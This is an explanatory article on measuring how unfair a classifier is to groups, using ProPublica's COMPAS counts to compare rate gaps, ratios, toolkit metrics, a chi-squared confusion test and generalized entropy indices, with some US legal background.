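# Measuring how unfair a classifier is to groups: rate gaps, axiomatic indices and population fractions

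## What a measure of group unfairness is meant to do

A classifier is a rule that assigns each person one label from a fixed set. Today it is usually a computer program fitted to past records. A bank may use one to sort mortgage applicants into likely payers and likely defaulters, and a health insurer may use one to identify members at risk of diabetes. A binary classifier has two possible labels, one called positive and the other negative. Group fairness is the area of machine-learning research that studies whether a classifier treats groups of people alike when the groups differ in race, sex, age, place of residence or some other protected attribute. A measure of group unfairness quantifies how far a classifier falls short of equal treatment. Several such measures are in use, and they can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

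Most measures of group unfairness start from three facts about each person: the true label Y (for a loan applicant, whether they repaid), the predicted label Ŷ and the group G. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a test "oblivious" if it uses only these three. Such a test ignores the personal details that went into the prediction and how the program combined them, so it can be used on a system whose workings are secret.

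A group's confusion matrix is a table with one row for each true label. Each row gives the share of the group's members with that label who receive each prediction.

| | Predicted negative (Ŷ = 0) | Predicted positive (Ŷ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Truly negative (Y = 0) | true negative rate | false positive rate |
| Truly positive (Y = 1) | false negative rate | true positive rate |

Every row adds up to 1, so the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) determine the whole matrix. Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026) use this row-by-row form in *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*. Many papers instead print raw counts in the four cells, and Defrance and De Bie (2023) divide each cell by the size of the group.

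The matrix leaves out how many people stand behind each row. For that one needs the group's share of the population, w, and its base rate, π, which is the share of the group whose true label is positive. The product wπ is the mass of the group's true positives, meaning their share of the whole population, and w(1 − π) is the mass of its true negatives. The base rate also links the matrix to the group's selection rate, the share of the group that receives the positive prediction whether rightly or wrongly:

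selection rate = (1 − π) × FPR + π × (1 − FNR)

### The COMPAS counts

The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a defendant as predicted positive if the score is 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", and as truly positive if the defendant was arrested again within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date do not count. "Positive" is therefore the unwelcome outcome here, whereas in lending or hiring it is usually the welcome one.

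| Group | True label | Rated low risk | Rated higher risk | Total | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 | 0.2919 |
| Black | New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 | 0.3091 |
| White | No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 | 0.2420 |
| White | New arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 | 0.1571 |

The counts are ProPublica's, and Downey (2018) obtained the same ones from the raw file. Each mass is a total divided by 6,150, the combined number of Black and white defendants. The file also includes 1,064 people from smaller groups, and dividing by all 7,214 would make every mass about 15% smaller.

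| Rate | Black | White | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% | 21.4 |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% | 19.7 |
| Selection rate (rated higher risk) | 58.82% | 34.80% | 24.0 |
| Base rate (new arrest) | 51.43% | 39.36% | 12.1 |

Among defendants the police did not arrest again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating (805 of 1,795 against 349 of 1,488). Among those they did arrest again, white defendants were more likely to have a low-risk rating, so both kinds of error disadvantaged Black defendants.

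The true label behind these figures records an arrest, so a person who reoffended unnoticed counts as someone who did not reoffend. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns that pretrial risk-assessment data can contain numerous measurement biases and errors. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found the score matched to the wrong criminal record in 3.75% of them.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. The file therefore includes 998 too many reoffenders, and its two-year reoffending rate is 45.1%, whereas a consistent cut-off gives 36.2%. Correcting this does not change the false positive rates, since they involve only people without a new arrest, and Barenstein found little change in the false negative rates. It does change the masses, so the mistake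 affects measures that weight rates by mass but barely affects those built from rates alone. Researchers still use ProPublica's files as published, which makes the uncorrected counts the common reference point.

### Two criteria of equal treatment

Demographic parity is the criterion that selection rates are equal across groups. For any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

where the bar reads "given that". Checking it takes no true labels, and Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. (Statistical parity is another name for the same thing.) Hardt and colleagues, following earlier critics, object to it on two grounds. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants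 from the other, provided that the percentages match. And where base rates differ, it rules out even a classifier that never makes a mistake.

Their own proposal, equalized odds, compares only people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

The line for y = 0 equates false positive rates. The line for y = 1 equates true positive rates, and so false negative rates too. Together, they require all groups to have the same confusion matrix. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022) extended this requirement to classifiers with more than two labels in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*. They rejected requiring only equal accuracy on each true label, because it matters to a patient which wrong diagnosis the classifier gives. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, but the criterion depends on true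 labels, which leads to the problems illustrated by arrest records.

COMPAS fails both criteria, and no useful classifier could have passed both on this population. If every group had the same false positive rate f and the same true positive rate t, then by the formula for the selection rate, two groups' selection rates would differ by (π_a − π_b)(t − f). This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or if t = f, in which case the prediction carries no information about the true label. Bargh and colleagues reach the same result and illustrate the second case with a made-up bank that preselects 30% of the mortgage applicants who will repay and 30% of those who will not, in each of two age groups. The bank meets both criteria exactly, but its selection is unrelated to repayment. If COMPAS had satisfied equalized odds at the rates that ProPublica reports for all defendants together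 (f = 32.35%, t = 62.60%), its unequal base rates would have left a selection gap of 0.1207 × 0.3025, or about 3.7 points. The actual gap is 24.0 points, so unequal base rates alone account for only a small part of it at that level of accuracy.

### From a criterion to a measure

A fairness criterion only tells us whether a classifier satisfies it. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) complained in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* that research had concentrated on this yes-or-no question and lacked a principled way to answer "if an algorithm is unfair, how unfair is it?" A measure is a formula for calculating how unfair the classifier is. It normally equals zero when the criterion holds and grows as the classifier departs from it.

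Most classifiers that anyone has reason to examine will fail equalized odds by some amount, and people want to know that amount. In theory, the criterion can always be satisfied. A program that gives everybody the same label satisfies it trivially, and Hardt and colleagues show how to adjust a finished classifier, with some randomization, so that it satisfies the criterion at the least possible loss. But the adjustment requires knowing exactly how predictions, groups and true labels are jointly distributed, while a designer has only a sample, and it can reduce accuracy. Equalized odds can also conflict with other criteria. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended the tool with a different set of statistics, and on one of these the groups look similar: of the defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants were later arrested again. When base rates differ, no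 imperfect classifier can equalize that figure and both error rates at once, except in degenerate cases. Sabato and Yom-Tov add that many designers use heuristic training methods that aim at fairness without guaranteeing it.

A measure of group unfairness has several uses. A designer choosing among imperfect classifiers usually weighs unfairness against accuracy. Researchers testing remedies need to compare unfairness before and after. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), an evaluation across eight domains, reports the gap in selection rates and the equalized-odds difference for each domain, with the accuracy cost where available. An outside auditor may have only aggregate figures. In Sabato and Yom-Tov's example, a health insurer publishes how many people in each US state it has classified as at risk of diabetes, government agencies publish the true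 rates, and the auditor wants to work out from these figures at least how unfair the unpublished method must be.

Regulators and companies need a threshold below which they will accept a disparity. They usually take it from the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) follows this rule in accepting any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. The rule was written for hiring, where being selected benefits the person, so the nearest equivalent in the COMPAS data is the share of defendants rated low risk. That share is 41.2% for Black defendants and 65.2% for white defendants, a ratio of 0.63.

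All of these uses require a careful choice of formula, as the COMPAS case shows. ProPublica repeated its analysis counting only "high" scores, 8 to 10, as positive predictions. The false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Both cut-offs violate equalized odds. Raising the cut-off roughly halves the gap in false positive rates, from 21 points to 11, but increases their ratio from 1.9 to about 3. A county that wanted the less unfair cut-off would therefore choose the higher one if it measured unfairness by the difference, and the lower one if it used the ratio.

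Speicher and colleagues construct a small example in which two ways of measuring unfairness rank a pair of classifiers in opposite orders. The classifiers, C1 and C2, each label the same ten people, who belong to three groups. The widest gap in false positive rates between any two groups is 67 points for both classifiers. The widest gap in false negative rates is 100 points for C1 and 67 for C2, which makes C1 look worse. Yet the index that Speicher and colleagues propose is 0.2 for C1 and 0.3 for C2. The version of the index used here measures inequality among the ten individuals and ignores which group each person belongs to, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. Somebody choosing between C1 and C2 has to decide whether gaps between groups or inequality among individuals matters more.

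### "Ad hoc" and "principled"

Researchers who debate these formulas call some measures ad hoc and others principled. An ad hoc measure is one that somebody chose for convenience, because it was easy to compute or to insert into a training procedure. A principled measure is one that researchers derived from something they had stated beforehand, which may be a meaning or a list of properties that any acceptable measure should have. Sabato and Yom-Tov start with a meaning. They decide that unfairness should be the fraction of the population that a classifier treats differently from a common baseline, and derive the formula from that. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2025), in *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers*, call the resulting measure Disparate Conditional Prediction (DCP). Speicher and colleagues start with a list of properties and arrive at inequality indices from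 economics.

The researchers who call gaps and ratios ad hoc are also offering a replacement. In 2025 slides presenting DCP, Sabato and colleagues write that "most previous unfairness measures are ad-hoc", and give difference-based and ratio-based measures as the two examples. Speicher and colleagues also call earlier designers' choices ad hoc, and point out that many of those designers ignored the relative sizes of the groups without saying why.

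In their 2022 paper, Sabato and colleagues wrote that they knew of no work explicitly proposing a measure of this kind for existing classifiers. They found constraints for training new ones, such as a requirement that two groups' false positive rates differ by less than some small amount. To have something to compare with, they summed the constrained quantities and used the sums as measures. Such a sum can fairly be called "ad hoc". A single gap is harder to dismiss because it has a plain meaning. For example, among defendants without a new arrest, COMPAS rated about 21 more of every 100 Black defendants as higher risk than of every 100 white defendants.

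Deriving a measure still leaves some choices open. Speicher and colleagues score individuals by assigning a benefit of 2 to a person who receives a favourable label undeservedly, 1 to anyone labelled correctly and 0 to a person wrongly denied a favourable label. They acknowledge that other values are possible and that the right ones depend on the context.

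## The case for simple gaps and ratios

Gaps and ratios leave fewer such choices. An auditor picks a rate, calculates it for each group, and takes the difference or ratio of the two values.

### Formulas and COMPAS values

Write SR, FPR and TPR for a group's selection rate, false positive rate and true positive rate, and let a and b be two groups. Three common measures need only one rate each:

demographic parity difference = SR_a − SR_b

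selection-rate ratio = SR_a / SR_b

equal opportunity difference = TPR_a − TPR_b

Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity in the same paper as equalized odds. It is the weaker criterion because it requires only equal true positive rates and places no condition on false positives.

Equalized odds concerns two rates and so produces two gaps. Researchers who want a single number combine them in one of these ways:

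larger gap = max(|FPR_a − FPR_b|, |TPR_a − TPR_b|)

average gap = (|FPR_a − FPR_b| + |TPR_a − TPR_b|) / 2

sum of gaps = |FPR_a − FPR_b| + |TPR_a − TPR_b|

The sum is always twice the average, so the two rank classifiers in the same order. All three measures are often called "equalized odds difference", so a published figure is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it. The table gives the values for Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, with "higher risk" as the positive prediction.

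| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 0.588 − 0.348 | 0.240 |
| Selection-rate ratio, lower rate over higher | 0.348 / 0.588 | 0.592 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.720 − 0.523 | 0.197 |
| False positive rate difference | 0.448 − 0.235 | 0.214 |
| Equalized odds, larger gap | max(0.214, 0.197) | 0.214 |
| Equalized odds, average gap | (0.214 + 0.197) / 2 | 0.206 |
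| Equalized odds, sum of gaps | 0.214 + 0.197 | 0.411 |
| Equalized odds ratio, smaller of two | min(0.235 / 0.448, 0.523 / 0.720) | 0.523 |

Some of these values depend on which label counts as positive. Equal opportunity concerns whether people who deserve the favorable outcome receive it. For a defendant, that outcome is a low-risk rating, so by that definition the measure should compare defendants without a new arrest. COMPAS rated 55.2% of the Black defendants and 76.5% of the white defendants in this group low risk. The gap of 21.4 points is the same size as the false positive gap when high risk is the positive label. Swapping the labels does not change the size of the demographic parity difference or the combined equalized odds differences, but it raises the selection-rate ratio from 0.59 to 0.63 and the equalized odds ratio from 0.52 to 0.59.

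Any other statistic of the confusion matrix can also give a gap. The seven criteria that Defrance and De Bie examine include equal accuracy and equal precision, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. On the COMPAS counts, the groups' error rates are 36.2% and 33.0%, only 3.2 points apart.

### What the toolkits report

Most developers call a function from a free software library rather than write these formulas themselves. Two of the best-known libraries are Fairlearn and AIF360 (AI Fairness 360).

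Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* defines the library's demographic parity difference as the highest group selection rate minus the lowest, and the demographic parity ratio as the lowest divided by the highest. For equalized odds, Fairlearn computes the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, and returns the larger gap by default or the average on request. The equalized odds ratio is by default the smaller of the ratios for those two rates.

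The user names a privileged and an unprivileged group, and AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's rate from the other's. It offers three versions of the equalized odds measure: the larger gap, the average of the absolute gaps, and the average of the signed gaps. IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* (2025) also describes the second version as a way to monitor models. The table applies these functions to COMPAS, with low risk as the favourable label and white defendants as the privileged group.

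| Toolkit and function | Formula | COMPAS value |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, equalized odds difference (default) | larger gap | 0.214 |
| Fairlearn, same function, "mean" option | average gap | 0.206 |
| AIF360, equalized odds difference | larger gap | 0.214 |
| AIF360, average absolute odds difference | average gap | 0.206 |
| AIF360, average odds difference | average of signed gaps | −0.206 |

The AIF360 documentation wrongly states that a signed average of 0 indicates equality of odds, because two gaps of opposite sign can cancel. Fairlearn's developers noticed this when they added their own average in *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, and chose to take absolute values. One of them would still generally advise computing the two error rates separately, because doing so makes any trade-off more explicit.

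On COMPAS, the gaps do not cancel in the signed average, but they nearly do under a different sign convention. The *Equal Odds Difference* in the documentation of Fairo, a software vendor, adds the gap in true positive rates to the gap in true negative rates. COMPAS rated Black defendants as higher risk more often, both among people who were arrested again and among those who were not, so these two gaps have opposite signs and their sum is 0.017. A user who saw only this figure might conclude that COMPAS nearly satisfies equalized odds.

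### Where the measures came from

Employers have used the selection-rate ratio to check tests and interviews since 1978, when several US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In 2010, Calders and Verwer used the difference in selection rates to score how much a classifier discriminates. Feldman and colleagues brought the ratio into computer science in 2015, in a paper on certifying and removing disparate impact. Hardt and colleagues moved attention to error rates in 2016.

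Much of the later work used these quantities to train new classifiers. Calmon and colleagues (2017) altered the training data so that the ratio of outcome probabilities between groups stayed within a set distance of 1. Donini and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to minimize errors while keeping the gap in average loss between the truly positive members of two groups below a small limit. Such a constraint needs a quantity that is easy to compute and reaches zero when the criterion holds. The quantity's exact scale matters little, because the designer tunes the limit by trial.

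This history supports the criticism that a sum of constrained quantities is an ad hoc measure. The criticism applies less to the older measures, because both regulators and Calders and Verwer used selection rates to measure disparity from the start.

### What gaps and ratios do well

A signed gap shows which group is worse off. If the Black false positive rate minus the white rate is +21.4 points, and false positives are unwelcome, then these errors burden Black people at a higher rate. An index of overall inequality or a fraction of the population usually requires a second calculation to show this. Some gaps also leave out the direction. Fairlearn's functions subtract the lowest group rate from the highest, so the result is never negative, and a user has to check each group's rate to see which group is worse off.

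A single gap is also easy to explain to a judge, a journalist or a defendant, because it is a number of people per hundred. The combined versions are somewhat harder to explain. The average gap of 0.206, for example, averages the gap among people without a new arrest and the gap among people with one, so it is not the gap for any actual set of defendants.

Statisticians have long known how uncertain a difference between two proportions is. If the proportions are p_a and p_b in samples of n_a and n_b people, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

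(p_a − p_b) ± 1.96 × √[ p_a(1 − p_a)/n_a + p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b ]

For the false positive rates, n_a is 1,795 and n_b is 1,488, and the interval for the gap runs from 18.2 to 24.5 points. The ratio is 1.91, and the usual formula gives an interval of 1.72 to 2.12. Anyone with the four counts can repeat the calculation in a spreadsheet. There is no equally simple formula for the larger of two gaps, and all of these intervals are less reliable when groups are small.

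The most technical argument is that gaps are linear in the predictions. If a classifier gives each person x a probability f(x) of receiving the positive label, a group's selection rate (SR) is the average of f(x) over its members, and its false positive rate is the average over its truly negative members. Changing one person's probability moves these averages by an amount that doesn't depend on anyone else's probability. A limit on the size of a gap becomes two linear inequalities, one for each sign. A limit on a ratio becomes linear after multiplying out. If SR_b is above zero, SR_a / SR_b ≥ 0.8 is the same condition as SR_a − 0.8 × SR_b ≥ 0.

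Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, use this property to derive the form of the best possible classifier under such a limit. Their measures compare each group with the whole population instead of with another group. Among Black and white COMPAS defendants combined, the selection rate is 49.2%. The Black rate is 9.6 points above that and the white rate is 14.4 points below, so the measured unfairness is the larger deviation, 14.4 points.

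Without a fairness limit, the classifier with the lowest expected loss predicts "positive" whenever the probability that the person is truly positive exceeds a cut-off, which depends on how heavily false positives are weighted relative to false negatives. Yang and colleagues add the limit through Lagrange multipliers, which penalise departures from it. Because the limit is linear, the best classifier still uses a cut-off, but it first subtracts from each person's score a weighted sum of the probabilities that the person belongs to each group. For demographic parity with known groups, this amounts to a separate cut-off for each group. The result applies to several protected attributes at once, such as race combined with sex, and to limits on either differences or ratios.

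Linearity makes a measure convenient for training, but it does not show that the measure captures what is wrong with an unfair classifier, since any weighted sum of rates is also linear. Training is still not simple in practice, because the rates are linear in the predictions f(x), but most models' predictions are not linear in their parameters.

People in regulated industries also already use gaps and ratios. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) list demographic parity and the adverse impact ratio among the usual measures in US housing and mortgage lending. They study how to search for a "less discriminatory algorithm", a model that performs about as well as the lender's existing one with less disparate impact. They propose comparing families of models early in development, which even a lender with few resources can do. The lender needs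 a number to rank the candidates by, and one that a regulator will recognize. Samad and colleagues still consider fairness metrics insufficient on their own, because they compare groups without accounting for bias already in the data.

### Legal use and its present state

US law gives the selection-rate ratio a narrower role than many machine-learning papers do. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms a group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it. In employment, disparate impact falls under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) summarizes the traditional three-step procedure. First, the plaintiff shows a significant statistical disparity caused by a specific policy. The employer may answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff must then show that a less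 discriminatory alternative exists.

The four-fifths rule applies only to the opening step, where it is one of many statistics a plaintiff can use. Fairlearn's developers point out in their guide that a ratio below 0.8 does not prove illegal discrimination, that a ratio above it does not make a system fair or even legally safe, and that the threshold has no validity outside US federal employment law. The rule is therefore no basis for deciding whether COMPAS's ratio of 0.63 reflects too large a disparity for pretrial release decisions.

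In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent. Knappenberger reports that the office would require an employer to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity. Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported that by August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission had also pulled back from disparate-impact cases. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission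 argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively force companies to make decisions by race.

The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. In its agenda, it projected a final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, though the National Law Review noted that no final rule had yet come out. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has since reached the White House for review. The EEOC's summary says that rescinding the guidelines would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them. Ogletree, an employment law firm, stresses that the agenda is a statement of intent and leaves existing law unchanged.

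Rescission would remove the best-known source of the 80% threshold, but it would not abolish disparate-impact claims. Under Title VII the EEOC can issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so the guidelines were always an interpretation of the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and workers can sue under it. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these provisions are among the few tools for holding automated hiring systems to account. She thinks the statute sets the right test for any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. The Supreme Court may narrow the doctrine further. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that the Court will hear a disparate-impact case with possible effects on employment law.

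New York City's Local Law 144 also uses a simple ratio. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic category by dividing the category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. This is the formula behind the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

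Ratios therefore still match legal practice in private lawsuits and in New York's audits, but they match what federal agencies will enforce much less closely than they did in 2024.

### Comparing whole confusion matrices

When there are many gaps to choose from, people can quote the one that best supports their case. A vendor defending COMPAS could quote the 3.2-point gap in error rates, and a critic the 24.0-point gap in selection rates. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Equal Confusion Fairness*, call this cherry-picking and note that AIF360 already contained more than 70 metrics. They propose comparing the groups' entire confusion matrices at once with a standard statistical test.

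They begin with raw counts. Each group gets one row, and each combination of true and predicted label gets one column. They then calculate the count that each cell would hold if the groups did not differ at all, which is the row total times the column total divided by the number of people. Applied to ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants, the method gives these figures:

| Outcome | Black, observed | Black, expected | White, observed | White, expected |
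|---|---|---|---|---|
| True negative | 990 | 1,279.5 | 1,139 | 849.5 |
| False positive | 805 | 693.5 | 349 | 460.5 |
| False negative | 532 | 596.8 | 461 | 396.2 |
| True positive | 1,369 | 1,126.2 | 505 | 747.8 |

Pearson's chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all the cells. Here it is about 358. If the groups did not differ, it would exceed 16.3 in only one in a thousand samples, so the test rejects equality.

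A large sample can make even a trivial difference significant, so Gursoy and Kakadiaris add a measure of size, the confusion parity error. It is the same as Cramér's V, a standard measure of association:

V = √[ (χ²/n) / min(q − 1, r − 1) ]

where n is the number of people, q the number of groups and r the number of cells in each confusion matrix. V runs from 0 to 1. For the table above it is √(358/6,150), or 0.24. By the usual benchmarks for two groups, anything between 0.1 and 0.3 is "small". That label sits oddly beside a false positive rate nearly twice as high for one group as for the other, and Gursoy and Kakadiaris themselves advise caution with such labels.

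Their own case study uses COMPAS's separate score for violent reoffending and covers 4,020 defendants. V is 0.12 between the sexes, 0.13 across six racial groups and 0.16 across combinations of race and sex, and every test is significant at the 0.001 level. The approach handles many groups, and classifiers with more than two labels, without a new formula, but it needs enough people in every cell. The paper cites a rule of thumb that the expected count should be at least five in 80% of the cells and at least one in all of them. The racial comparison fails both conditions because it includes only 26 Asian and 7 Native American defendants. This hardly affects the overall result, because most of the chi-squared total comes from the large Black and white groups.

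"Equal confusion" is stricter than equalized odds. Equalized odds compares people who have the same true label, whereas Gursoy and Kakadiaris compare each cell as a share of the whole group, so groups with different base rates fail even if the classifier treats them identically. For example, a classifier that made no mistakes about the 6,150 COMPAS defendants would put 1,901 Black and 966 white defendants in the true positive column and all the others in the true negative column, yet its V would be 0.12, half of COMPAS's value. Gursoy and Kakadiaris acknowledge that their criterion is strict and that a classifier can meet it only in special cases. They want practitioners to come as close as possible to all the main criteria together. But practitioners can't tell from V alone how much of a disparity comes from the classifier and how much from the base rates.

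A follow-up test identifies the cells responsible. For each cell, it divides the difference between the observed and expected counts by its standard error and flags results beyond ±3.29. Among the violent-reoffending scores, Black defendants have many more true positives (+9.6) and false positives (+8.5) than expected and far fewer true negatives (−13.1). When the groups are split by sex, this pattern appears among Black men, but no cell for Black women passes the threshold. The false positive rate is 31% for Black defendants and 15% for white defendants. One sentence in the paper gives the rate for Black defendants as 69%, but its table shows that 69% is the share of Black non-reoffenders correctly rated not risky.

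Base rates affect this test too. COMPAS missed 63% of the white defendants who went on to commit a violent offence and 38% of the Black defendants who did, a gap of 25 points. Yet there were 110 white false negatives, close to the expected 111, and the test flags neither group for false negatives. White defendants reoffended less often (12% against 21%), and their smaller number of reoffenders offsets the higher share that COMPAS missed. The disparity appears only in the true positive column, where it is mixed with the difference in base rates. To interpret the flagged cells, Gursoy and Kakadiaris compare the groups' recall, specificity and precision one at a time.

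## Deriving a measure from properties it should satisfy

An auditor choosing among dozens of metrics can list the properties, or axioms, that a measure must satisfy and reject any formula that fails one. Economists have long chosen among indices of income inequality this way. The method is appealing because people can debate an axiom without knowing whose case it will help. A vendor and a critic who disagree about which COMPAS gap matters may still agree that a measure should not change merely because a county's population doubles, and each such agreement rules out some formulas.

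Speicher and colleagues applied this method to classifiers, partly because each technique for training fair classifiers used its own proxy for unfairness, so nobody could compare the results of two techniques on one scale.

### From predictions to benefits

Their starting point is to treat a prediction like an income. Each person receives a benefit, and the classifier is unfair to the extent that benefits are unequal. With 1 as the favourable label, person i has the benefit

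b_i = ŷ_i − y_i + 1

This is the scale of 2, 1 and 0 described earlier. Other benefit values tie the index to one of the usual group criteria:

| Criterion | True positive | True negative | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness (the formula above) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Equal accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal false positive rates | left out | 1 | 0 | left out |
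| Equal false negative rates | 1 | left out | left out | 0 |

Benefits must not be negative, and at least one must be above zero. Beyond that, the choice of benefits depends partly on whose interests count. A defendant wants a low-risk rating even if it is wrong, whereas the public may prefer an accurate one.

### The axioms and the index

Speicher and colleagues take their axioms from the economics of inequality:

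- Anonymity: if two people swap benefits, the index stays the same. Who someone is should not affect how unequal a distribution is.
- Population invariance: copying every person k times leaves the index unchanged, so an auditor can compare a small county with a large one.
- The transfer principle, also called the Pigou–Dalton principle: moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, must lower the index.
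- Zero-normalization: the index is zero when everybody has the same benefit.
- Scale invariance: multiplying every benefit by the same positive number changes nothing, so the unit of benefit doesn't matter.
- Subgroup decomposability: however one divides the population into groups, the index is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. An analyst can then see how much of the inequality follows the lines of race or sex. The well-known Gini index fails this test.

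The generalized entropy index satisfies all six. For n people with mean benefit μ, and a constant α other than 0 or 1, it is

E_α = [1 / (nα(α − 1))] × Σ [(b_i/μ)^α − 1]

Speicher and colleagues use α = 2 in their experiments, which gives half the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean):

E_2 = ½ × [(mean of b²)/μ² − 1]

They cite a 1980 theorem by the economist Anthony Shorrocks, which shows that among decomposable indices, this family is the only differentiable one that is both population- and scale-invariant. The restriction to decomposable indices is needed because Atkinson's index, discussed below, is differentiable and has both invariances but is not decomposable.

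For groups of size n_g with mean benefit μ_g, the two parts at α = 2 are

between groups = ½ × [Σ (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)² − 1]

within groups = Σ (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)² × (the index calculated inside group g)

Scale invariance is the only one of the six axioms with an obvious alternative. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) uses translation invariance, under which adding the same amount to everyone's benefit leaves the measure unchanged. The difference matters because the "+1" in the benefit formula is a convention. Replacing it with "+2" would make the benefits 3, 2 and 1, which would preserve every difference between people but cut the index to a quarter of its value whenever the original mean is 1.

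No useful measure can be invariant both to multiplying all benefits by a positive constant and to adding a constant to each. If a measure had both properties, an auditor could multiply all benefits by a tiny positive number and then add 1 to each without changing the result, even though everybody's benefit would now be almost 1. A continuous measure that is zero at perfect equality would therefore have to be zero everywhere.

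### The ten-person example

The example from the first section, in which two classifiers label the same ten people, can now be worked through in full.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C1 prediction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
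| C1 benefit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 prediction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C2 benefit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both classifiers have a mean benefit of 1. The squared benefits add up to 14 for C1 and 16 for C2, so the indices are ½ × (1.4 − 1) = 0.2 and ½ × (1.6 − 1) = 0.3.

C1 makes two false positives and two false negatives, an error rate of 40%. C2 makes three of each, an error rate of 60%. Whenever the two kinds of error are equally common, the mean benefit is 1 and the index is half the error rate. So in this example, calling C2 "more unfair to individuals" only means that it makes more mistakes.

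Splitting the index by group reverses the ranking. Under C1 the groups' mean benefits are 1, 1.25 and 0.75, so the between-group part is 0.025 and the within-group part is 0.175. (A diagram in the paper attaches the last two means to the opposite groups, which does not affect the totals.) Under C2 all three means are 1, because each group contains one false positive and one false negative, and the extra benefit of the first offsets the missing benefit of the second. The between-group part is therefore zero, even though the groups' false positive rates are 100%, 33% and 100%. In general, a group's mean benefit is 1 plus its selection rate minus its base rate, so the between-group part is zero whenever that difference is the same for every group, whatever the error rates.

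The between-group part tends to be small, as the COMPAS counts show. With low risk as the favourable label, the benefit is 2 for 993 defendants, 1 for 4,003 and 0 for 1,154, which gives an index of 0.184. The mean benefit is 0.926 for Black defendants and 1.046 for white defendants, so the between-group part is 0.0018, about 1% of the total. Speicher and colleagues also found a small between-group part when they trained their own models on ProPublica's data. For logistic regression, it peaked at about 0.01, while the index came close to 0.6 at some cut-offs.

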